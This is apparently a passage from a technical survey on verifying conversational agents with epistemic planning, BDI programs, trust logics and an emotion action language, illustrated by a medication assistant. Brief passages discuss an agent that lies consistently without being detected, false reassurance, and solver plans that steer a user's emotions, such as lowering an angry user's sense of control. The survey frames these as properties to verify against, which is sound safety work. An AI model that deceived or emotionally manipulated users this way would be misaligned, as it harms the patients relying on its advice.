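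Aucher and Bolander studied epistemic planning, the search for actions that bring about a desired state of knowledge or belief. Bolander's *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) introduces it with the example of a father who has to collect a birthday present without his daughter finding out. The plan existence problem is to decide whether any finite sequence of the available actions leads from a given epistemic model to one that satisfies a given goal. If the goal describes a violation, the system is safe exactly when no plan exists.

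A program can try all sequences of one action, then all sequences of two, and so on. If a violation is possible, the program will eventually find it. If none is possible, the program stops only if it runs out of new models, which may never happen because nested beliefs can keep producing them. This is a problem for verification, which aims to show that no violation is possible. Bolander and Andersen point out that a planner can give up after a reasonable time. If a verifier does the same, it has not proved the property.

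No search method can remove this difficulty in general. Bolander and Andersen proved that plan existence is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly in every case. Their proof covers knowledge with negative introspection, actions that can change facts, and three parties, or two if the goal may mention common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on). It relies on the fact that no algorithm can determine for every Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape, whether it will ever halt.

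Bolander and Andersen represent the tape as a chain of worlds, one for each cell, with links that alternate between two parties, as in the chain of text messages. The world for the cell under the machine's head also carries the machine's internal state. An action writes a new symbol in that cell, moves the head to a neighbouring cell, and adds a cell at the end if the machine needs one. A plan that leads to the halting state exists exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that decides whether a plan exists would also solve the halting problem.

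Aucher and Bolander showed that plan existence is undecidable for two or more parties even if actions, such as a remark about side effects, change only beliefs. This holds whether or not the parties have negative introspection, meaning that they know what they don't know. To prove this, Aucher and Bolander stored numbers in the lengths of chains of worlds, which actions can extend or shorten without changing any fact. Three such chains suffice to run a machine with two counters, for which the halting problem is also undecidable. Plan existence is undecidable even for a single party without negative introspection, but decidable for one with both positive and negative introspection.

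It matters a great deal what the availability of an utterance can depend on. The table summarises results for two or more parties. The last result is from an April 2026 preprint by Achilleos.

| An utterance may depend on | Utterances change only beliefs | Facts can change too |
|---|---|---|
| plain facts | decidable | decidable |
| what someone believes about the facts | undecidable (Achilleos) | undecidable |
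| what someone believes about another's beliefs | undecidable | undecidable |

Achilleos uses a puzzle with blocks that carry one string of symbols on top and another below. The task is to line up blocks, with repeats allowed, so that both rows spell the same string. For example, placing the blocks 0/01 and 10/0 in that order makes both rows spell 010. No algorithm can determine for every set of blocks whether a solution exists. In the proof, some actions add a block by extending two chains of worlds, and others remove matching symbols from the ends. The goal is reachable exactly when both chains can disappear completely.

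Ordinary conversation comes close to meeting these conditions. A user asks whether a drug is safe only when unsure about it, and an honest agent says only what it believes. Both rules make an utterance depend on someone's beliefs, so such dialogue falls outside the decidable row, which does cover a recorded message that plays at nine every morning. Undecidability applies to whole classes of problems, though, and the machines in these proofs are contrived. A search may well terminate for a particular medication assistant, but nobody can guarantee that it will for every such assistant.

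Limiting an agent to a finite list of permitted messages does not guarantee a finite search. *Small Undecidable Problems in Epistemic Planning* (Lê Cong, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber, 2018) shows that epistemic planning is undecidable even with two parties, six facts, a fixed goal and a single fixed action, when only the starting model varies from problem to problem.

### Perfect recall

Another approach adds knowledge to an ordinary transition system with finitely many states, where each party observes part of the current state at every step. Under perfect recall, each party remembers all its observations, so it considers possible every run that would have produced the same observations so far. The product construction also assumes perfect recall.

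*Model Checking Knowledge and Time in Systems with Perfect Recall* (van der Meyden and Shilov, 1999) studies the case where the parties also know how many steps have passed. Whether model checking is decidable depends on the language used to state the property. If the language includes both common knowledge and the temporal operator "until", as in "the user is unsure until the agent replies", model checking is undecidable. With common knowledge but without "until", it is decidable and needs memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With "until" but without common knowledge, it is decidable, but the known upper bound on the computation required grows extremely fast with the nesting depth of knowledge operators.

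For example, the original medication model has six states. To judge what the user knows, a program can record the actual state and the set of states the user considers possible, which gives at most 6 × 2⁶ = 384 different records. To judge what the agent knows about the user's knowledge, it must record the actual state and a set of those records, which gives up to 6 × 2³⁸⁴, or about 10¹¹⁶. Each further level puts the previous number in the exponent. The number is finite at every level, but common knowledge has no deepest level, so no such record is sufficient for it. Combining common knowledge with "until", which can reach any distance into the future, allows a formula to describe a computation of unlimited length. Without "until", the property covers only a fixed number of future steps.

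Patients do not have perfect recall. If the modelled user and the agent each remember only the last five messages, their knowledge depends on a limited number of observations and the whole system is finite again. But people don't forget messages in the order they received them, and a patient may remember only a warning from a month ago.

### Making the search finite

Achilleos shows that the search is finite if the property concerns only what one user knows about the drug, with no nesting, and the user has negative introspection. Each message then only removes worlds, so no useful sequence of messages is longer than the number of worlds at the start. The problem is NP-complete, so a proposed plan is easy to check, but all known methods of finding one can take exponential time.

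Public statements are manageable for several parties too, because they never add worlds. *Small Undecidable Problems in Epistemic Planning* notes that planning with public actions is decidable when the starting model is finite. Both parties can see every message in a chat window, but the messages aren't fully public, because the agent can't see whether the user read, understood and accepted them. Event models describe these uncertainties.

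*Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2019) outlines a simple explanation for the decidable row of the table. If utterances depend only on plain facts, a program can tell whether an utterance applies in a world from the facts in that world alone. To judge beliefs nested two deep after the utterance, it needs to know beliefs only to depth two beforehand, and there are finitely many possibilities. If each utterance depends on somebody's belief, the program needs beliefs to depth three before the last utterance, depth four before the one preceding it, and so on back to the start of the conversation.

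For the same reason, the designers must limit nesting in the model itself, not just in the property. For instance, they can make the search finite by assuming that the user never reasons beyond "the agent thinks that I think" and discarding everything deeper after each message. This assumption is plausible for someone asking about pills but poor for two people who are trying to deceive each other.

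Limiting the length of the conversation also works. Five possible messages per turn over twenty turns give 5²⁰ sequences, about 95 trillion, though merging may reduce the work considerably. But a proof for twenty turns doesn't cover the twenty-first, which matters for a medication assistant whose user comes back every day.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) uses a neural network to guide the search towards the goal. This can help a verifier find a violation sooner, but the network's guidance can't prove that no violation exists. *Reasoning About Knowledge on Regular Expressions is 2EXPTIME-complete* (2025) concerns public observation logic, in which each world has a pattern of expected observations. Such a pattern could describe a conversation that opens with a greeting, continues with any number of questions and ends with a warning. Reasoning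 in this logic is decidable even though the patterns allow unlimited repetition, but the time required can grow doubly exponentially, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a problem of size n.

A more radical simplification is to stop tracking individual beliefs. In *TOMA*, Erdogan, Dignum and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent working with people can't track everything they believe and should condense those beliefs into higher-level concepts such as trust. The agent does this using explicit rules in epistemic logic, which social roles and norms can trigger. In their example, a human doctor and a software doctor disagree about a diagnosis. The human relies on the interview and physical examination and wants to disregard the test results. The software doctor can decide whether to insist or give way based on how much it trusts the human and how much the human seems to trust it, without reviewing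 all their beliefs about the tests.

TOMA's abstractions would give a model checker far fewer states to check. Two levels of trust with three values each have nine combinations, compared with billions for twenty separate beliefs. But TOMA's abstractions are meant to help an agent make good decisions quickly, whereas an abstraction for verification must not hide any violation. Two users who trust the agent equally may have opposite beliefs about alcohol, and a proof based only on trust can't distinguish them. Erdogan and colleagues also warn that abstractions can oversimplify and may lag behind when a situation changes quickly.

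### Checking a single conversation

These problems arise from asking about every possible conversation. *To Be Announced* (2020) traces the undecidability of epistemic planning to the unlimited repetition of actions, not to the starting model or the goal. If the conversation is given, a program can apply one update per utterance, merge bisimilar worlds and check the property at the end. This always terminates because the product of a finite model and a finite event model is finite. It is feasible as long as merging keeps the models small, as it does with the repeated remark about the drug.

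A question about everything the agent could say next can have a computable answer if the starting model is fixed. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and French (2024), in *Undecidability of Quantified Announcements*, study logics that can express "some announcement would make this true". With several parties, no algorithm can decide for every formula of these logics whether any model satisfies it. In a given model with ten worlds, however, a true public announcement can only delete some of the nine non-actual worlds, so there are at most 2⁹ = 512 outcomes to check, however many sentences the language contains.

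To check a single conversation, the designers still have to supply the user's initial beliefs, an event model for each utterance and a revision policy. A program can then compute that, after the agent's reassurance and the pharmacist's remark, Anna still believes the drug is safe and Ben no longer does. To apply the result to a real patient, the designers need to know whether the patient resembles Anna or Ben, which a transcript that ends before the pharmacist speaks may not show.

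## Representing intentions, goals and trust

Designers can know exactly how an agent revises its beliefs if they write the rules themselves, whereas a transcript may not show how a patient revises theirs. Designers can write such rules in a BDI agent, a program that stores its beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures that a model checker can read. The agent's beliefs are what it treats as true, perhaps wrongly. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now.

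### An agent with its mind in its code

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, define belief, goal and intention precisely enough to check them. An agent believes a claim if the claim follows from its stored beliefs by the inference rules of its programming language. It has a goal if the goal is on its list of goals, and it intends to achieve that goal if it has also selected a plan for it. One of their example properties is that if a rescue robot believes it has found a trapped human, then eventually it either believes the human is free or intends to free them. The model checker runs the agent's program through every possible execution, so the designers don't need a separate model of the agent, which could contain mistakes.

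Dennis and colleagues first work out from the program which perceptions can reach the agent, and the model checker then tries every combination of them. They leave the outside world out of the model and need no user model, because any user, however unusual, is just a source of perceptions.

A small medication agent shows what such a proof covers. *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) describes a minimal BDI language in which a program repeatedly perceives, selects the highest-priority plan whose conditions match its beliefs, and carries it out. Suppose an agent in this language can hold three beliefs: that the user has asked whether the drug is safe, that the user drinks alcohol, and that the user abstains. When a user has asked, the first draft of the agent warns them if they drink and otherwise tells them that serious side effects are rare.

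| The agent believes that the user | First draft | Revised program |
|---|---|---|
| asked | reassure | ask about alcohol |
| asked, drinks | warn | warn |
| asked, abstains | reassure | reassure |
| asked, drinks, abstains | warn | warn |

In the last row, the user has said both at different times. The agent does nothing unless the user has asked, so these rows cover every case in which it speaks, in conversations of any length.

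The first draft never reassures a user who it believes drinks, but it does reassure a user when it knows nothing about their drinking. It therefore fails the stricter property that it reassures only users who it believes abstain. The revised program has an extra plan for this case and satisfies both properties. The difference between the two properties is easy to overlook. Engineers would normally prove that nothing bad ever happens, but Dennis and colleagues propose to prove that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. Their formula requires this, but they paraphrase it as the agent never believing that something bad happens. An agent with no information satisfies the paraphrase but violates the formula.

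Even the revised program will reassure a user who drinks and denies it. Dennis and colleagues accept this limit and guarantee only the system's decisions, not its effects on the world. The designers can add an assumption, such as "users answer questions about alcohol truthfully", as a separate logical statement and derive a stronger conclusion from it. This makes the assumption explicit, whereas in a detailed model of the environment even the modellers might not notice it. Trying every combination of perceptions makes the search larger.

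Such a proof covers what the agent decides to say given its beliefs about the user, but not how the user interprets it. Dennis and Oren address part of that problem with a dialogue in which two participants, for instance a person and the agent, disagree about why a BDI program acted as it did. They reveal their versions of events to each other bit by bit until they find where the versions diverge. The article doesn't cover how the participants then revise their beliefs.

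### When a program believes what its messages express

Agent communication languages are standard message formats for programs that different teams have written. Singh (1998) traces the first important one, KQML, to a US defence research project of the late 1980s. A later standard, FIPA, has a message type called "inform", which a program should send only if it believes the content. This is a problem because most software has no list of beliefs. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) points out that agents could verify that others follow the rule only through some form of mindreading.

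In *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages*, Wooldridge (2000) considers how to give these languages a verifiable semantics, so that an independent observer could determine whether a program conforms to it. To check a rule like FIPA's, which requires a program to hold the belief its message expresses, the observer has to know when a program counts as having that belief.

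Suppose one program looks up a drug in a table of safety data and reports what it finds, while another prints "the drug is safe" in reply to every question. If the drug is safe, both send the same message. Most people would say that the second program has no belief about the drug, but they would have to look at its code to tell. A third program might add up a thousand numerical weights and print the sentence if the total exceeds some threshold. An observer could read all of its code and still not know whether to call this a belief, and more data would not help without a definition of belief to apply. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language* (2011) concludes that there is in general no principled way to attribute mental states to arbitrary pieces of software.

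A BDI language supplies such a definition. The same article gives a semantics for messages between agents written in AgentSpeak, and notes that it formally applies only to AgentSpeak agents. In these languages, beliefs affect what the program does, because it consults its stored beliefs when it selects a plan. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) used model checking to test whether agents in another BDI language, MABLE, follow the rules for the messages they send. Even with a definition, the computation can be demanding. *Internalising Interaction Protocols* cites Wooldridge's criticism that complexity is a "major obstacle", because the rules are often written in a logic that combines several mental attitudes.

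2APL and 3APL avoid this difficulty. According to the same work, a message in these languages changes only two beliefs: the sender believes that it has sent the message, and the receiver believes that it has received one. Those beliefs are nearly always true and easy to check. In Brahms, by contrast, the receiver also adopts the message's content. Neither extreme matches how a patient responds to hearing that side effects are rare.

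People and language models are harder cases than AgentSpeak agents, for nearly opposite reasons. When a user says "I'll take it tonight" and the pill is still in the box the next morning, the user may have forgotten, had second thoughts or never meant it. The words and the outcome are the same in all three cases, but the distinction between them is clear enough, and further evidence may help tell them apart. For example, someone who forgot will probably take the pill after a reminder.

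Engineers can read every number in a language model's network, but nothing marks any of them as a belief that the drug is safe. An engineer could propose that a certain pattern of activity counts as that belief, but would then have to show that the pattern affects the model's output as a belief would, for instance that the model's advice about doses and alcohol changes when the pattern does. Adding an explicit list of beliefs to the software around the model doesn't solve this problem, because the model may generate text that contradicts the list. The same problem applies to intentions, which matters for any definition of manipulation that requires intent.

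### What a party is publicly committed to

Singh proposes shifting the focus from the representations inside individual agents to the social interaction between them. In a social semantics, a term from the title of Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (2000), a message changes the commitments between the parties. An assertion commits the speaker to a claim, and a promise to an action. An observer can track these commitments using only the transcript and the rules for when a party incurs, fulfils, withdraws or breaks one.

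For example, the medication agent says on Monday that the drug is safe with alcohol and on Tuesday that it isn't, without withdrawing the first statement. Anyone who reads the log can see the violation, whether a BDI program, a language model or a pharmacist wrote the messages.

This approach leaves out the agents' private beliefs and intentions. An agent that lies consistently never contradicts itself, so its lies go undetected until someone compares its claims with the facts. Designers could add a rule that each assertion also commits the speaker to being sincere, but an observer checking sincerity would face Wooldridge's question again.

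The loss is greater on the user's side. A user who replies "OK" to the agent's reassurance may be recorded as accepting it, but still think the drug is dangerous and not take it. The designers can't state the property "no user leaves the conversation with a false belief about the drug" in terms of commitments alone. This limitation hardly matters when two companies' programs negotiate a delivery, but the property may be the most important one for a health assistant.

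### Goals that change through interaction

Designers who model the user's intentions need rules for how those intentions change. A person's intentions can change even when they still want the same things. De Giacomo and Lespérance (2020), in *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus*, build on an earlier theory in which a party's goals are ranked by priority and may conflict. The party intends each goal that is compatible with what it knows and with the higher-priority goals it intends.

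Suppose a patient wants, in order of priority, to avoid being poisoned, to lower their blood pressure, and to take no pills. The patient knows that only a certain pill will lower their blood pressure. Going down the list, the patient keeps the first two goals, skips the third because it conflicts with the second, and so intends to take the pill. The agent then tells the patient that the pill is poisonous when combined with a medicine they can't stop taking. Lowering their blood pressure now conflicts with avoiding poison, so the patient skips that goal and keeps the goal of taking no pills. The patient now intends not to take the pill, although their desires and the order of those desires haven't changed.

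Conversation can also change the goals themselves. De Giacomo and Lespérance represent this with the Elementary Pragmatic Model, which psychiatrists developed for family therapy. In their example, Fred wants to play cards or watch a movie, and Barney suggests watching a movie or having tea in the garden. They could also go out. The four activities fall into four regions: proposed only by Fred (cards), only by Barney (tea), by both (the movie) and by neither (going out). A relational style specifies which regions Fred includes in his new goal, so there are 2⁴ = 16 styles. The table shows six of them.

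| Fred's style | What Fred wants afterwards |
|---|---|
| keeps only what they share | movie |
| keeps his own proposals | cards or movie |
| takes over Barney's proposals | movie or tea |
| accepts both | cards, movie or tea |
| opposes whatever Barney proposes | cards or going out |
| rejects everything proposed | going out |

In most styles, Fred drops his old goal and adopts the new one at the same priority. The new goal still serves the most specific broader goal compatible with Barney's proposal, which here is doing some activity. De Giacomo and Lespérance prove that Fred has the new goal after the interaction, and that it becomes an intention if it is compatible with his more important goals.

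The theorems assume that Fred's style is known. Without it, a verifier can conclude nothing about what Fred will want. Each region in the example contains exactly one activity, so the sixteen styles lead to all sixteen possible sets of activities, from none to all four. The designers can therefore rule out a result only by assuming that Fred does not have the style that leads to it.

De Giacomo and Lespérance cite studies in which people use all sixteen styles, but mostly keep their own proposals or settle on what they share. They add that nobody has measured how often people switch from one style to another, which a verifier would need to know for any conversation with more than one exchange. Someone who alternates between stubbornness and compromise has the same overall frequencies as someone who is stubborn for six months and then compromises for six months, but the two would respond very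 differently to a second proposal. The transition rules are missing for lack of this data. The theory also has no method for recognising a style from what people say, which De Giacomo and Lespérance leave to future work.

### Planning to change someone's mind

An agent may aim to change a user's intentions. *Cognitive Planning in Motivational Interviewing* (Lorini, Sabouret and colleagues, 2022) formalises a counselling method that helps people notice a conflict between what they do and what they want. Earlier automated interviewers followed prewritten dialogue trees, whereas the paper's agent plans its own questions and statements. Cognitive planning extends epistemic planning from beliefs to desires and intentions.

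The logic separates explicit beliefs, which are entries in a party's belief base, from implicit beliefs, which follow from those entries. The agent has both kinds, but the person has only explicit ones. This is more realistic than the possible-worlds models, in which the user believes everything that follows from the leaflet. A woman can believe that she has a long commute and works in an office without having concluded that her life is sedentary. Much of the agent's work is pointing out such conclusions.

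The agent can make a claim in two ways. If it says "I think you need exercise", it adds to its belief base that the woman believes the agent thinks so. If it says "You need exercise", it adds that the woman believes she needs exercise. In the formal definition, neither statement changes her own belief base. Lorini and colleagues justify this by saying that they model planning from the agent's perspective. But it means that a plan succeeds when the agent believes it has convinced her, and leaving out "I think" is enough to make the agent believe this. A proof about such an agent therefore has the same limit as the proofs of Dennis and colleagues.

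The agent first looks for a sequence of statements that will achieve its goal. If it finds none, it looks for yes-or-no questions to ask beforehand. A strong plan must leave the agent with statements that achieve the goal for every possible combination of answers, and ten questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A weak plan only has to work if the person answers yes to every question. The coaching agent uses weak plans and makes a new one after each round of answers. Its goal is that the woman either exercises regularly or realises that not exercising conflicts with her desires.

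1. The agent asks whether she practises a sport regularly. A yes would already meet the goal, but she says no.
2. It asks whether she wishes to be in good health, whether she spends a lot of time in traffic as a commuter, and whether she has an office job. She says yes to all three.
3. It tells her that her commute and her job make her life sedentary, and then that with such a life she won't be in good health unless she exercises.

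The agent's conclusions depend on its core beliefs, which it never revises. For example, it believes that people know their own desires and whether they exercise, and that anyone who spends a lot of time commuting in traffic to an office job leads a sedentary life. The last belief may be false for someone who cycles to work. If an answer contradicts a core belief, the agent disregards the answer. Otherwise it accepts the answer and gives up any other beliefs that conflict with it.

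Unlike epistemic planning in general, this kind of planning is decidable. The agent has a finite list of permitted statements, and each only adds an entry to its belief base. Repeating a statement has no further effect, so the shortest successful plan never repeats one. Deciding whether a formula of the logic can be true is NP-complete, and deciding whether one follows from the agent's information is co-NP-complete. Deciding whether a plan made up of statements exists is in the class Σ₂ᴾ, as is deciding whether a weak plan with questions exists. Roughly, a program could solve either problem by guessing a plan and checking it using a solver for NP-complete problems, though the search can take very long in the worst case.

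A verifier could also use the same search to check, for example, whether any permitted sequence of statements leads the agent to believe that a patient now intends to stop taking a drug. If no such sequence exists, that is useful to know about the agent, but it gives little assurance about the patient, who may react to a statement in ways the agent doesn't represent. Lorini and colleagues planned to test the coaching agent with people. They also left for later the obstacles that keep people from acting on their desires, such as a fear of injury or doubts about their own ability.

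### Trust as a probability

How people react to a statement depends partly on whether they trust the speaker. The TOMA framework condenses many beliefs into a level of trust. In *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) calculate a degree of trust from probabilistic beliefs. They are concerned with overtrust as well as distrust, and mention a driver who died while relying on a Tesla's autopilot.

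"Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems" starts from a stochastic multiplayer game, a transition system in which all parties choose their actions at once, and the state s and the joint action a determine a probability distribution T(s, a) over the next states. In the paper's example, Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he can turn the 15 dollars into 40, and then either split the 40 evenly or keep it all. If both care only about money, Bob will keep all 40, so Alice will not invest. Real people don't reliably behave this way, and one explanation is that Bob values Alice's trust.

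Huang and colleagues add goals and intentions to the state of the game. A player can have several goals, which are abstract and fairly stable, but only one intention at a time. Each intention corresponds to a strategy, which gives the probability of each action. Alice invests with probability 0.9 if her intention is active and 0.3 if it is passive. Bob may have the goals of a long-term investor or an opportunist, and he intends either to share or to keep the money. Each player sees the other's actions, but not the other's goals or intentions.

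Before each action, the parties can change their goals and intentions. A cognitive mechanism specifies which ones a party may adopt in each state, and a cognitive strategy gives the probability of adopting each. These probabilities can depend on everything that has happened so far. For instance, Bob intends to share if he is an investor and his belief that Alice is active exceeds a threshold.

A preference function gives the probabilities that each party initially assigns to the others' mental states, which the party then updates as it observes what the others do. Suppose Bob at first thinks Alice is as likely to be active as passive, and that she invests with probability 0.9 if active and 0.3 if passive. If she invests, his probability that she is active rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, Bob will share. Had he started at 0.25, the same investment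 would have raised the probability only to 0.5, and he would keep the money.

The trust operators come from a psychological theory with three main concepts. Alice has competence trust in Bob if she believes he is able to do something, and disposition trust if she believes he is willing to do it. She has dependence trust if she believes she needs him for it or is at least better off relying on him. The degree of trust is an expected value, weighted by belief. For example, Alice may believe with probability 0.6 that Bob intends to share the money, in which case he certainly will, and with probability 0.4 that he intends to keep it. Her disposition trust that he will share is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Her competence trust may be higher, because she may be sure that he could share if he wanted to.

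The resulting logic, PRTL, can express properties such as "Alice will eventually trust Bob with probability at least 0.8 to share". Designers can also use it to define overtrust, for example as a driver trusting the car with probability at least 0.9 to brake in time when the actual probability is below 0.8.

Model checking PRTL is undecidable in general. Huang and colleagues attribute this to beliefs and intentions depending on the whole history, which makes the structure to be searched infinite. If Alice and Bob play repeatedly and Alice's intention stays the same, each time Alice invests, Bob's odds that she is active are multiplied by 0.9/0.3 = 3. Each time she refuses, they are divided by 0.7/0.1 = 7. After k investments and l refusals, the odds are 3ᵏ/7ˡ times their starting value. Because 3 and 7 are different primes, no two combinations of k and l give the same odds. So even with two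 intentions and two actions, Bob can have infinitely many beliefs, and his next intention can depend on which one he holds.

Huang and colleagues also identify restrictions on the logic and on the system that make the problem decidable, and in some cases tractable. In the game, for example, if the property concerns only the first twenty rounds, there are at most 231 combinations of k and l, so Bob has at most that many different beliefs about Alice's intention. If the property concerns only which intentions Bob considers possible, and not how probable they are, the checker only has to track the intentions he hasn't ruled out.

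Rounding probabilities also makes their number finite, but it can distort the result. Suppose Bob starts with a probability of 0.5 that Alice is active and rounds to the nearest tenth after every round. If she invests three times in a row, his probability rises to 0.8, then 0.9, then 1. Once he is certain that she is active, he will never change his mind, even if she never invests again. With exact probabilities, two refusals would bring him back below 0.5.

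These calculations assume that both parties have perfect recall and that Bob knows how likely an active or a passive Alice is to invest. To apply them to a medication assistant, the designers would need to know how likely users think a careful or a careless agent is to say a given sentence. If a user thinks both are equally likely to say "serious side effects are rare", hearing it does not change the user's trust. If the user thinks a careful agent is three times as likely to say it, hearing it triples the user's odds that the agent is careful. A user who has often heard false reassurances may think a careless agent is more likely to say it, and will trust the agent less after hearing it.

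## Representing emotions and rules for how they may change

A user who discovers that the medication agent gave false reassurance may become angry as well as less trusting. The 324-state model has a variable for anxiety but none for anger. The designers could add variables for anger, guilt, relief and other emotions, but sixteen emotions that are each present or absent allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations. They would also need a separate rule for how each message affects each emotion, and would have no guidance on how those rules should relate to one another.

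### Emotions as combinations of appraisals

According to appraisal theories, a person's emotion depends on how they evaluate an event. Suppose a user's pills don't arrive. A user who blames the pharmacist and thinks that complaining will help is probably angry. One who blames a snowstorm but can still collect the pills is more likely to be frustrated, and one who is snowed in may be sad. The event is the same, but the users differ in whom or what they hold accountable and in how much control they think they have.

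Brännström and Nieves (2026), in *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming*, describe emotions in this way. Their model follows a 1996 theory by the psychologist Ira Roseman and has four variables:

- *need consistency*, which they also call importance, is low, undecided or high;
- *goal consistency*, or how attainable the person's goals seem, is low, undecided or high;
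- *accountability* lies with the person, with someone else or with the environment, or is undecided;
- *control potential*, or how easy the situation seems to control, is low, undecided or high.

| Emotion | Need consistency | Goal consistency | Accountable | Control potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | high | low | other | high |
| Frustration | high | low | environment | high |
| Sadness | high | low | environment | low |
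| Fear | undecided | low | environment | low |
| Hope | undecided | high | environment | low |
| Distress | low | low | environment | low |
| Joy | high | high | environment | undecided |
| Relief | high | high | environment | undecided |
| Guilt | high | high | self | high |

The variables have 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 108 combinations. Sixteen of them are named emotions. The rest don't need names, because a designer can write a single rule about goal consistency that applies to every combination. The coding also shows what an agent would have to change to move a person from one emotion to another. Fear and hope, for example, differ only in whether the person's goals seem attainable.

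However, the four variables do not distinguish some emotions from each other. Joy and relief have the same values, so no rule can treat them differently. People feel relief when a danger has passed, but none of the variables records the earlier danger. Brännström and Nieves acknowledge that formalising a psychological theory involves interpreting it, and another reader of Roseman might well choose other values.

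### The rules of C-MT

Brännström and Nieves write their model in C-MT (Mind Transition Language), an action language that extends an earlier one for biological systems. An action language is a notation for specifying when actions can happen and what they change. A fluent is a statement whose truth can change over time. C-MT separates observable fluents about the environment from unobservable mental fluents, such as "goal consistency is low". A mental state contains one mental fluent for each variable, so the state space is the product of the variables' sets of values.

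C-MT also separates the agent's actions from the human's. Its rules about the mind take these forms:

- *Influences*: an action changes a mental fluent under certain conditions. For example, bad news influences goal consistency to become low if it was high.
- *Facilitates*: a mental state makes the human act. If anger facilitates complaining, an angry user complains unless another rule prevents it.
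- *Contravenes*: a mental state prevents a human action.
- *Forbids to cause*: if certain mental fluents hold now, certain others must not hold at the next step, whatever action takes place.

Only "forbids to cause" expresses something that the earlier language could not. A collection of such rules defines a belief graph, which has a set S of mental states and a set E ⊆ S × S of valid transitions. Without any forbidding rules, all 108² = 11,664 transitions are valid, including those from a state to itself. The rule "high goal consistency forbids to cause low goal consistency" removes the 1,296 transitions from the 36 states with high goal consistency to the 36 with low goal consistency.

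A trajectory ⟨s₀, A₁, s₁, …, Aₙ, sₙ⟩ alternates between states and sets of actions and must obey every rule. Variables keep their values unless something changes them. The designers can add observations, such as that the user was hopeful at the start or that the agent broke bad news at step 2. The rules and observations together form an action theory, which is consistent if at least one trajectory fits them all.

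To find trajectories, a program translates the theory into answer set programming, in which the programmer states rules and constraints and a solver searches for solutions. Brännström and Nieves present a proof that the solver's solutions correspond exactly to the trajectories. Answer set programming can express search problems in NP. Finding a trajectory with a fixed number of steps is such a problem because a program can check a proposed trajectory one step at a time.

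### A trajectory that one rule blocks

Suppose a user hopes that a new drug will lower their blood pressure, and the agent then learns that the drug won't work for them.

1. The user starts in the state Hope, with undecided need consistency, high goal consistency, the environment accountable and low control potential.
2. The agent breaks the bad news. By the influence rule, goal consistency falls from high to low, and the other three variables stay the same.
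3. The resulting state would be Fear.
4. High goal consistency forbids to cause low goal consistency, so this transition is invalid and the trajectory doesn't exist.

If the agent can say something else, the theory may still have other trajectories for it to choose from. But the agent can't reach Fear by lowering goal consistency in stages, because other rules also forbid the drops from high to undecided and from undecided to low. Brännström and Nieves used the solver to search for a six-step plan from Hope to Fear and found none.

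### Pleasant emotions and useful ones

The rule that blocks the bad news comes from hedonic emotion regulation, which aims to increase positive emotions and decrease negative ones. Utilitarian emotion regulation accepts an unpleasant emotion if it will be useful later. For example, anger may be useful in a confrontation. Brännström and Nieves interpret both theories in terms of the four variables and write 16 hedonic and 23 utilitarian forbidding rules.

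| Variable | Hedonic principle | Utilitarian principle |
|---|---|---|
| Need consistency | high is good only with high goal consistency | high is good |
| Goal consistency | high is good | low or undecided is good if need consistency is high |
| Accountability | environment is best | self is best, or environment if control potential is high |
| Control potential | high is good if goal consistency is at least as high as need consistency | high is good |

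Suppose the agent has to warn a user that the drug is dangerous with alcohol. If the warning makes the user's goals seem less attainable, it conflicts with the hedonic principles. The utilitarian principles favour the warning if the matter is important to the user and the user feels in control, so the agent should add that the user can avoid the danger by not drinking.

Brännström and Nieves ran the solver on every pair of the sixteen named emotions under each set of rules, which makes 2 × 16 × 16 = 512 runs. In each run it looked for a six-step plan that leads from one emotion to the other. The runs took between 0.009 and 0.046 seconds, with an average of 0.012. These times reveal little about larger models, because almost any method could search 108 states quickly. The reported results include the following:

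| The emotion is reachable | Hedonic rules | Utilitarian rules |
|---|---|---|
| from all sixteen emotions | Hope, Joy, Relief, Liking, Pride, Guilt | Frustration |
| from three to six emotions | – | Anger, Regret, Disgust, Shame, Guilt |
| only from itself | Dislike, Regret, Fear, Sadness, Surprise | – |
| never | Anger, Frustration, Shame | Hope, Relief, Dislike, Fear, Distress, Surprise |

Brännström and Nieves consider these results broadly in line with psychological research and take this as support for their formalisation. The support is weak, because no people took part in the runs and the rules came from the same research, so a good match is expected. The mismatches are more informative. Guilt is reachable from every state under rules meant to favour pleasant emotions, because its need and goal consistency are both high, as they are for joy. Fear is unreachable under the utilitarian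 rules, although the paper cites work on how fear helps people pursue their goals.

To turn anger into liking, the solver's plan first lowers the user's sense of control and how much the situation matters to them. It then restores some control, makes the user's goals seem attainable, and finally makes the situation matter somewhat more again. Changes to control potential made up 80% of the first steps in the hedonic plans, while 60% of the utilitarian plans started with changes to accountability. The solver does not determine whether an agent may make angry people feel powerless so that they will like someone. That depends on which changes count as violations.

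### Gaps in the safety theorems

Brännström and Nieves also state a theorem about each set of rules. The hedonic invariant is that need consistency never exceeds goal consistency, on the scale low < undecided < high. According to the theorem, if the first state of a trajectory satisfies this invariant, every later state does too. The invariant is weaker than its name suggests, since distress and guilt both satisfy it.

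The hedonic rules in the paper's formal definition do not guarantee even that. Suppose a distressed user, whose need and goal consistency are both low, learns that the missed doses matter a great deal. Need consistency becomes high, and the user is now sad. This violates the invariant, but none of the sixteen rules forbids the step. The proof does not cover this case because it uses the old value of need consistency where it should use the new one.

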